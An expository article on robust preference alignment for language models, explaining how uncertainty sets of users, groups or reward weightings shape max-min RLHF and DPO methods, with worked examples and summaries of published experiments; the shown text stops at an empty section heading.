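# Specifying the set of possible users in robust preference alignment

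## Robust alignment and the set of possible users

Robust preference alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers when those people disagree. Ordinary preference training infers a single standard of quality from everyone's judgements. A robust method starts with a set of possible users, called the uncertainty set, finds the user the model serves worst, and trains the model to do as well as it can for that user. Someone must specify this set, which may be a list of groups, every weighting of a list of qualities such as helpfulness and brevity, a margin around the collected data, or a set of user types that an algorithm finds in the data. These options include different users, so they can produce different models.

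### Learning from comparisons

Most preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as the dominant way to align language models with users' intentions. A developer trains a model on a large body of text, then on demonstrations of good answers, and then asks annotators to compare pairs of the model's answers. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In an example they take from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the two answers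 and the annotator's choice.

To get from choices to a measure of quality, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

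If two responses have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to choose either. The user chooses a response with a reward 1 higher than the other's 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to all of one user's rewards for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so it matters only when comparing rewards between users.

The developer then fits a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer has given way to one that returns a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the fit minimises

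$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which amounts to finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. A second round of training adjusts the policy $\pi$, meaning the language model regarded as a rule that gives each response a probability. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

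Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without some such penalty, training can push the policy toward bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: each response's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and a loss on the policy itself remains:

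$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss. Each step raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to comparisons that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. The log ratio acts as an implicit reward, so DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption even though it trains no separate reward model.

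### One reward for people who disagree

None of these formulas has a variable for the person who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the low-income students.

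A numerical version uses one prompt and three possible responses: detailed, medium and brief. Eighty per cent of users like detail and twenty per cent like brevity. Users in each group share the same reward function, so each group is a user type.

| | Detailed | Medium | Brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail users (80%) | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Brevity users (20%) | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Average over all users | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

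Suppose the rewards are known and on a common scale, and there is no KL penalty, so the policy can assign any probabilities to the three responses. Training on the average reward then puts all the probability on the detailed response. Detail users receive a reward of 2 and brevity users receive 0, although the medium response would give everyone 1.2.

In practice the developer doesn't have this table, only pooled comparisons from both camps. If each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the detailed response beats the medium one in 60% of comparisons, medium beats brief in 68%, and detailed beats brief in 73%. No single reward function produces all three numbers. A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 0.40 and a 68% win rate to a lead of 0.74, so detailed should lead brief by 1.14 and beat it 76% of the time, not 73%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali,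 Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, in general, a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising the pooled loss pulls the model's predicted choices towards the average of the groups' choice probabilities, with each group weighted by its share of the data. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often in the example, the fitted reward puts detailed about 0.35 above medium and medium about 0.69 above brief. This is the majority's ranking, and the brevity users' opposite ranking only makes the gaps smaller than they would be for the majority alone.

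Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to simulate the choices of two groups of annotators. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model predicted the groups' choices on test data with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. The language model GPT-2, trained on the pooled data, produced very positive text but did not keep it short. Simulated annotators are adequate for demonstrating the mechanism, but they can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be among real people.

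An average of choice probabilities can also rank responses differently from an average of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and give an example in which the two rankings differ. Three equally common types of user judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths, so DPO ranks them first. In the detail-and-brevity example, both averages happen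 to rank the detailed response first.

### The max-min objective

Whose benefit, then, should training maximise? Liu and colleagues list the candidates as an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or a "robust aggregate", and treat the choice among them as a question to settle before any fitting. Robust alignment takes the last option and writes it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ V_u(\pi),$$

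where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $V_u(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ to its member $u$: the expected reward under $u$'s reward function, less the KL penalty where there is one. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. The principle has critics. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward, on grounds that concern how much comparisons can reveal about rewards in the first place.

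When the members are user types, the objective depends on which types are in the set, not on how common they are, so the 80% and 20% drop out. If a developer overlooks brevity users and puts only detail users in $\mathcal{U}$, the max-min policy is again the detailed response, now with a reported worst-case value of 2. The optimisation would be correct and the guarantee would hold for everyone in the set, but a fifth of the actual users would receive nothing. A set that is too broad also does harm, since the policy may serve real users worse in order to protect one who does not exist.

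### Users, populations and datasets

The letter $u$ in the objective has stood for a user so far, but published methods put three different objects in that place.

The most direct choice is a set of reward functions, one for each user or user type. The set can come from a finite list of groups that someone names in advance, each with its own reward function, or from a mixture of types that an algorithm infers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the second approach as one in which developers posit latent preference types and infer them from the data along with the policies.

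A set can also contain populations, which are probability distributions over user types. The value of a policy to a population is the average over its members, and this average can hide poor results for the people a robust method is meant to protect. Suppose the developer in the example believes that brevity users make up between 10% and 30% of the public. The worst population for the detailed response has 30% brevity users, and the response still averages 1.4 there, against 1.2 for medium. The robust policy is therefore the detailed response, even though brevity users receive 0 from it. If the set also included a population made up entirely of brevity users, the detailed response's worst-case value would be 0. Methods that consider every weighting of a fixed list of rewards work with populations, using the weights as population shares, though the same weights can also describe one person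 who cares about several qualities at once.

Divergence balls normally contain something further from users: probability distributions over labelled comparisons, in effect the datasets that might have been collected. In Xu, Vemuri and colleagues' *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and the set contains every distribution of such points within a stated distance of the one that produced the training data. The objective turns from values into losses:

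$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\pi)\big],$$

where $z$ is a data point, $\ell$ is the DPO loss on it and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions. A low loss means that the policy's implicit reward predicts the labels well, which is a different achievement from giving some user a good answer.

Distributions over comparisons can also shift when users' preferences stay the same, because different prompts arrive or annotators see different pairs of responses. That alone can alter what pooled training learns. Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Such a set of distributions can also include some that no possible mix of users would produce. For example, no mixture of detail and brevity users could generate a distribution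 in which detailed beats medium, medium beats brief and brief beats detailed. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that robust versions of DPO assume a fixed dataset, whereas in online training the policy writes the responses that annotators compare, so the distribution shifts as the policy learns. It therefore places the uncertainty set around the source of the labels.

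Group methods can cross these levels by grouping people but taking the worst case over data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts with named groups of people, but it minimises the worst group's DPO loss and defines the uncertainty set as all mixtures of the groups' datasets.

Some worst-case methods cover uncertainty about a single reward rather than differences between users. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes the practice of training several reward models on the same task and scoring each response by the lowest of their outputs. These models are competing estimates of one reward, so more data should bring them together, but it would not reconcile users who want detail with users who want brevity. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces reward functions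 with a set of tables, each giving the probability that any response beats any other. The size of the set can represent either the error from a finite sample or the variation between groups of annotators, and a set large enough for one may be far too small for the other.

### Whether the policy knows who is asking

The worst case also depends on what information the policy receives. In the example, a policy that receives the user's type along with the prompt can give detail users the detailed response and brevity users the brief one. Both types then receive 2, so there is no conflict for a max-min objective to resolve. Personalised alignment pursues this possibility by studying how to produce outputs that reflect what *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls "a specified user, group, or reward tradeoff".

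Group Robust Preference Optimization attaches the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can respond differently to each group. Ramesh and colleagues note that the groups can still fare unequally, because one may have supplied less data or have preferences that are harder to learn. Worst-group training then gives more weight to the group that the shared model serves worst.

Chakraborty and colleagues want a single policy for everyone, and so do Shirali and colleagues, who consider it essential when a user's type is unknown at the time of the request. They add that a single policy may be preferable even when types are known, for instance where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Such a policy must use the same probabilities over the three responses for both camps, and no choice of probabilities gives both camps 2. A good worst-group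 score from a policy that uses group labels is therefore not evidence that a policy without them would be a fair compromise.

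## A finite set of user groups

The simplest uncertainty set is a list of $K$ groups, with one reward function for each. The developer looks for the policy whose value to the worst-off group is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}} V_k(\pi).$$

The example has two groups, detail users and brevity users. The detailed response gives detail users a reward of 2 and brevity users 0, the brief response does the reverse, and the medium response gives both groups 1.2. The max-min policy therefore always gives the medium response. Randomising doesn't improve on this, because the two groups' rewards sum to at most 2.4 for any response, so no policy can give both groups more than 1.2. For example, an even chance of the detailed or brief response gives each group an expected reward of only 1.

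Taking the worst case over every population that the groups could form leads to the same policy. Let $\alpha$ list the groups' shares, and let $\Delta_K$ be the simplex, meaning all lists of $K$ non-negative weights that sum to one. Then

$$\min_{k} V_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\alpha\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k V_k(\pi).$$

A weighted average can't fall below the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when the worst-off group has all the weight. The identity therefore holds only if the set includes populations made up entirely of one group. It fails for the developer who allows only populations with 10% to 30% brevity users, which is why the detailed response was the robust choice in that case.

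The max-min policy also maximises a weighted average for some fixed weights. In the example, medium has the highest average whenever brevity users have between 40% and 60% of the weight, although they make up only 20% of users. A max-min method can therefore work by reweighting the groups, if it can find suitable weights.

### Training for the worst labelled group

Group Robust Preference Optimization searches for those weights during training. Ramesh and colleagues assume that every comparison carries a label for the annotator's group, and they merge the label with the prompt $x$ to form $x_g$. In place of the DPO loss on pooled data, they minimise the largest of the groups' losses:

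$$\min_{\pi}\max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the $N_g$ comparisons from group $g$, out of $N$ in total. The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, then draw one of its comparisons.
2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
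3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Move the policy's parameters down the gradient of $\ell$, by an amount proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with a fifth of the data is sampled a fifth of the time, but each of its comparisons counts five times as much. The updates multiply together, so a group's weight depends on all its losses so far. Suppose two groups of equal size start with weights of 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and one comparison from each gives losses of 0.9 and 0.5. Their weights become 0.60 and 0.40. If the gap in losses persists, the weight keeps moving towards the first group.

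Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Their conditions hold when only the last layer of a language model is fine-tuned, but generally not when the whole model is. Their error bound also grows with the square root of $N/\min_g N_g$, the ratio of the dataset's size to the smallest group's, so one very small group can slow convergence for all groups.

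To test the method on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They used Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. Each country's most popular answer was the chosen response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. They replaced the DPO loss with identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose squared loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses and so doesn't reward widening the gap without limit. Over five random seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the countries' losses were closer together. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues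 attribute that low accuracy to the base model, which was already worse at ranking those countries' answers.

The model did not have to compromise between these countries, because each prompt began "Opinion of people in", followed by the country's name, so it could give one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the label is in the prompt, the rewards are known and the policy can take any form, the ordinary KL-penalised solution for each group's reward also solves the robust problem. In the example, if the prompt included the user's type and there were no KL penalty, each type would get its favourite response under either objective. Worst-group training then has only unequal learning to correct, and Ramesh and colleagues accordingly report little advantage from it when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

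Their synthetic experiments separate these causes. They used two artificial groups and 300 comparisons to test the robust method against a simpler correction that weights each comparison inversely to its group's size. The simpler correction did nearly as well when the groups differed only in size, but the robust method had a clearly lower worst-group loss when the groups also differed in which responses their members compared, and so in difficulty.

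The groups' preferences do conflict in one variant. The policy's input features were the same for both groups while their reward parameters were mirror images, so the policy couldn't distinguish between the groups. Robust DPO had the smallest worst-group reward error of all the methods, where reward error is the reward lost by taking the action that the trained policy ranks highest. Robust IPO lowered the worst-group loss on held-out comparisons, but its worst-group reward error was higher than that of ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A developer who monitored only the loss would have wrongly concluded that robust IPO gave the worst-off group better answers than ordinary IPO.

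### Finding groups when there are no labels

The developer often doesn't know which group an annotator belongs to, or which division into groups matters. MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from the annotators' choices and then trains one policy that receives no group label, so the policy's behavior has to be a compromise between groups with conflicting preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility theorem about training on a single pooled reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the value it would get from a policy trained for that group alone, minus the value it gets from the pooled policy. For a group $u$ with population share $\eta(u)$, the theorem gives

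$$\text{gap}_u\ \ge\ c\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)\,\epsilon.$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their choice distributions, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between their probabilities of choosing the first. Detail users choose the detailed response over the brief one 88% of the time and brevity users do so 12% of the time, so $\epsilon$ for that pair is 0.76. The factor $1-\eta(u)$ is 0.8 for the brevity users and 0.2 for the detail users. The guaranteed gap is therefore larger for groups that are small and have unusual preferences. The positive constant $c=\lambda_\psi/(64 D^2 L_\pi \beta^2)$ combines the strength of the KL penalty ($\beta$), the reward model's features ($D$ and $\lambda_\psi$) and the smoothness of the policy's log-probabilities ($L_\pi$).

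The exact formula deserves some caution because its proof squares an earlier bound on the error in the reward parameters but leaves $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$ unsquared. Squaring these terms as well makes the guaranteed gap smaller, though still above zero. The proof also assumes that the single reward reproduces the pooled choice probabilities exactly, which a Bradley–Terry model generally can't do.

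A more basic limitation is that a max-min policy also has an alignment gap. In the example, the medium response gives each type 0.8 less than a policy of its own could. The theorem is a reason not to expect one pooled reward to suit everybody, but it does not show that the worst-off group's value is the right thing to maximise.

The clustering algorithm needs linked comparisons, meaning several comparisons known to come from the same annotator. It starts with $K$ reward models. For each annotator, it multiplies the probabilities that each reward model assigns to that person's choices, and it assigns the person to the model with the highest product. It then refits each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

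The example shows why it helps to link each annotator's choices. If the algorithm already has the correct rewards and sees one choice between the detailed and brief responses from each annotator, it will put 12% of annotators in the wrong group, because that is how often people choose against their type. With three such choices from each annotator, the error falls to about 4%. The algorithm assigns each annotator entirely to one group and ignores how common each group is, unlike the mixture models that estimate the types' shares. The example does not establish whether real annotators' choices determine the groups at all.

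In each round of policy training, the algorithm estimates the current policy's average reward under every group's reward model, picks the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the example, a policy that starts by giving the detailed response serves the brevity users worst, so the next updates favour the brief and medium responses. Once the detail users become the worst-off group, the updates favour the detailed and medium responses. The changes to the brief and detailed responses largely cancel, while both sets of updates make the medium response more likely. Choosing the worst-off group requires the separately fitted reward models to share a scale.

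### The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF

For the main experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. They created three pairs of user groups with opposing preferences. In P1, one group wants answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other wants answers that only a PhD student in the field could. In P2, one group prefers concise answers and the other very informative ones. In P3, one group prefers friendly, witty answers and the other unfriendly ones. Each pair had 60 simulated training users, 30 per group, and the algorithm fitted two reward models. After four iterations, it had put every user in the correct group. The test was easy because the instructions were direct opposites and $K$ was set to the true number of groups.

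On the same pair, P1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 0.704 with equal groups to 0.42 at a ratio of ten to one. Most of the drop had already occurred at two to one, where accuracy was 0.488.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies on 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 judging how often each policy's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's by a given group's standard. The win rates, in per cent, were:

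| Training | P1 simple | P1 expert | P2 concise | P2 informative | P3 friendly | P3 unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

On P3, max-min training scores 55.56 for the minority group, much better than the 45.00 of the single reward trained at 10:1. But the two appear to differ in the balance of their training data as well as in method. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their training users as evenly split between the two groups, and only the single-reward models as trained on biased data. If the max-min policy learned from balanced data, the fair baseline is the single reward at 1:1. Against that baseline, max-min training leads on P3 by 1.9 points for the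 friendly group and 2.9 for the unfriendly one. Its only large lead is 8 points, for the expert group in P1. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 points, so most of these differences could be chance. All six favour max-min training, which is mild evidence for it.

The only test with groups of unequal size is the small film-review experiment with GPT-2, where the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short, while the single-reward policy did not. This shows that the method can stop a majority from overriding a minority's preference. But a review can be both short and positive, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group can gain only if the other loses.

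### Between the average and the worst case

Max-min training ignores how many people pay for an improvement to the worst-off group. In the example, moving from detailed to medium costs each detail user 0.8 and gains each brevity user 1.2, and the objective would recommend the same move if brevity users were one in a thousand. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the objective can be too conservative, and propose a compromise:

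$$\min_{\pi}\ (1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)\;+\;\chi\,\max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ define an average over groups, and $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. If we use rewards instead of losses and set $\mu$ to the population shares, the detailed response in the example scores $1.6(1-\chi)$ and the medium response scores 1.2 for every $\chi$. The detailed response scores higher only when $\chi$ is below 0.25.

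The weights in the average matter as much as $\chi$. Ramesh and colleagues allow equal weights for all groups. With equal weights, the detailed response averages only 1, and the medium response wins for every value of $\chi$, including zero. A developer who weights the groups equally gives each brevity user four times the influence of each detail user, even before adding any robustness.

The compromise is equivalent to taking the worst case over a smaller uncertainty set, which contains group weights of the form $(1-\chi)\mu+\chi\alpha$, where $\alpha$ ranges over the whole simplex. When $\chi$ is 0.25 and $\mu$ holds the population shares, the brevity users' weight can lie anywhere between 15% and 40%. At 40%, the detailed response averages exactly 1.2, which is why the choice switches there. So $\chi$ can express a belief about how far the future population might differ from the present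 one, as well as an ethical preference for the worst off. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

### When the worst-off group is small

If a group supplies few comparisons, its reward model will be inaccurate however much weight the group gets, and a max-min method may then optimise hard for something its members don't want. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this by repeating the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and the minority came near parity with the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data.

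The method fits each group's reward only on that group's comparisons, so the standard bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times larger than it would be with the whole dataset.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that groups share part of their reward models. They write the reward parameters of group $u$ as

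$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the columns of the matrix $B$ stand for traits that people may care about, and $w_u$ is a list of non-negative weights, summing to one, that describes how much the group cares about each. Every comparison helps to fit $B$, and a small group's own data has to determine only its few weights. In practice they add a shared linear layer to the reward model, followed by one output for each group. This version takes the group labels as given.

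How much a minority group gains from sharing $B$ depends on how much its rewards have in common with those of other groups. In the example, $B$ might have one column for the detail users' rewards and one for the brevity users'. The detail users put no weight on the second column, so their comparisons contain no information about it, and the brevity users would be no better off than with a separate model. The error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues state doesn't reflect this dependence. It shrinks with the size of the whole dataset for every group, however small. That can't hold without some condition on the group's own data, since $w_u$ would be undetermined for a group that supplied no comparisons.

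Their experiments use simulated groups with a trait in common. In the film-review task, the majority wants short reviews, while the minority's score gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The other task uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups there give 20% of the weight to a correct answer, but the majority gives the remaining 80% to brevity and the minority gives it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The policies were a GPT-2 model and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average scores by the minority's standard were:

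| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on the film reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics problems. Sharing a layer brought scores closer to those figures at every minority size in the film-review task. In the mathematics task, it helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, and hurt at 15% and 20%. This may be because a shared layer is fitted mostly to the majority, which hurts once the minority has enough data for its own model. The amount of data can't fully explain the results, because separate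 rewards did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority.

### Disagreement inside a group

Both methods treat a group as one user type, so a max-min policy protects each group's average reward but not the reward of every member. Suppose the developer in the example divides users by age, and 80% of each age group likes detail. Both groups then have an average reward of 1.6 for the detailed response, 1.2 for the medium one and 0.4 for the brief one. The max-min policy gives the detailed response and has a worst-group value of 1.6, but users in both groups who prefer brevity receive 0. Data preparation in the global opinion experiment had a similar effect, because an answer favoured by 40% of a country could appear only as a rejected response if another answer was more popular.

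Smaller groups would be more uniform, but each would supply fewer comparisons, which brings back the problem of learning their rewards. People also belong to several groups at once, such as an age band and a level of expertise, and separating every combination of $K$ overlapping groups can produce up to $2^K$ groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a way to keep overlapping groups while learning from one comparison per user. For a fixed prompt with a fixed list of responses, their algorithm maintains a probability distribution over the responses and a weight for each group. Each user's responses come from a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups, and each comparison updates all of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training. As in Group Robust Preference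 Optimization, the policy requires a user's group memberships when it responds.

Brodkey and colleagues also judge each group by its distortion, which is the average utility the group could get from its own best fixed distribution over responses, divided by the average utility it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it could under any single distribution for all its members. Brodkey and colleagues object that Group Robust Preference Optimization controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss may still be far from its own best.

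The problem appears in the example if the brevity users' rewards are halved and the policy can see each user's type. Brevity users then get at most 1, from the brief response. If they receive it, the worst-case value is 1 whether detail users receive the detailed response, worth 2 to them, or the medium one, worth 1.2. A max-min objective therefore ranks these two policies equally, although the detail users' distortion is 1 under the first and 1.67 under the second.

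The guarantee covers all the groups at once. With utilities between 0 and 1 and Bradley–Terry choices, each group's distortion approaches at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

as the number of comparisons grows, where $b$ measures how strongly a difference in utility affects a user's choice. The rewards in the original example run from 0 to 2, which corresponds to $b=2$ and a limit of 1.31. Each group would thus get at least 76% of the best average it could have from one fixed distribution. Brodkey and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor in general, because a user's group may reveal nothing about his or her preferences.

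Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person in the training data. The six overlapping groups were everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. Nash learning from human feedback, which ignores groups and seeks a single distribution that no alternative beats in the population's comparisons, did worse than both, at 1.28. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to groups chosen without looking at the data first.

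Their analysis also measures the disagreement that a group average hides. It compares what members would get if each received their favourite response with what they get on average from the group's best single distribution. For an age group in the example, those figures are 2 and 1.6, a difference of 0.4. The difference is zero for a group made up only of brevity users. A smaller difference gives a stronger guarantee. With unlimited comparisons, including the disagreement term raises the age group's guaranteed average from 1.22 under the general bound to 1.47. This guarantee still applies only to the average. The detailed response gives the age group a distortion of exactly 1, the best score a fixed response can achieve, even though the brevity users in the group receive 0. The disagreement term would show their loss, but calculating it requires the members' utilities. Brodkey and colleagues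 had these from the coffee ratings, but a developer with only comparisons does not have them.

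## All weightings of a fixed list of rewards

A developer who can't say which groups will use a model may still be able to list the qualities that users care about, such as helpfulness, brevity and safety. Suppose each of $d$ qualities has a known reward function, and that these rewards share a scale. A user is then a weight vector $w$, a list of $d$ non-negative weights that sum to one, and that user's reward for a response is

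$$w\cdot r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

The largest uncertainty set of this kind is the whole simplex, which contains every possible weighting. For a policy that doesn't know $w$, this infinite set gives the same protection as a list of only $d$ users.

### Why the worst case lies at a corner

Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the policy's expected reward for quality $i$, less any KL penalty. The weights sum to one, so the penalty counts exactly once whatever they are, and the value to user $w$ is linear in $w$:

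$$V_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ \min_i V_i(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal for a user who puts all the weight on the quality with the lowest value, and that user's weights are at a corner of the simplex. Maximising the worst case over the simplex is therefore the same as maximising the worst case over $d$ imaginary users who each care about only one quality.

The algebra is the same as for mixtures of groups, but each corner there was a group that someone had identified, while a corner here puts all the weight on one reward and may not describe anyone. For example, a person who cares only about safety would be content with a model that refused every request, and the max-min policy makes everyone else's answers worse if that is needed to raise this person's value.

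In the running example, the detail users' rewards can serve as a reward for detail and the brevity users' rewards as a reward for brevity, with $w$ now the weight on detail. The detailed response is worth $2w$, the brief one $2(1-w)$, and the medium one 1.2 whatever the weight. Over the full simplex, their worst cases are 0, 0 and 1.2 respectively, so the max-min policy gives the medium response.

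Regret has its worst case at a corner too. The regret of user $w$ is

$$R_w(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-V_w(\pi).$$

The value of each alternative policy $\pi'$ is linear in $w$, so the maximum over these policies is convex. Subtracting the linear $V_w(\pi)$ gives the regret, which is therefore also convex. The regret of a user with mixed weights is then at most the weighted average of the regrets at the corners, which can't exceed the largest of them. In the example, the medium response has a regret of 0.8 at each corner and no regret when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, where it is the user's favourite.

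### Finding the robust policy

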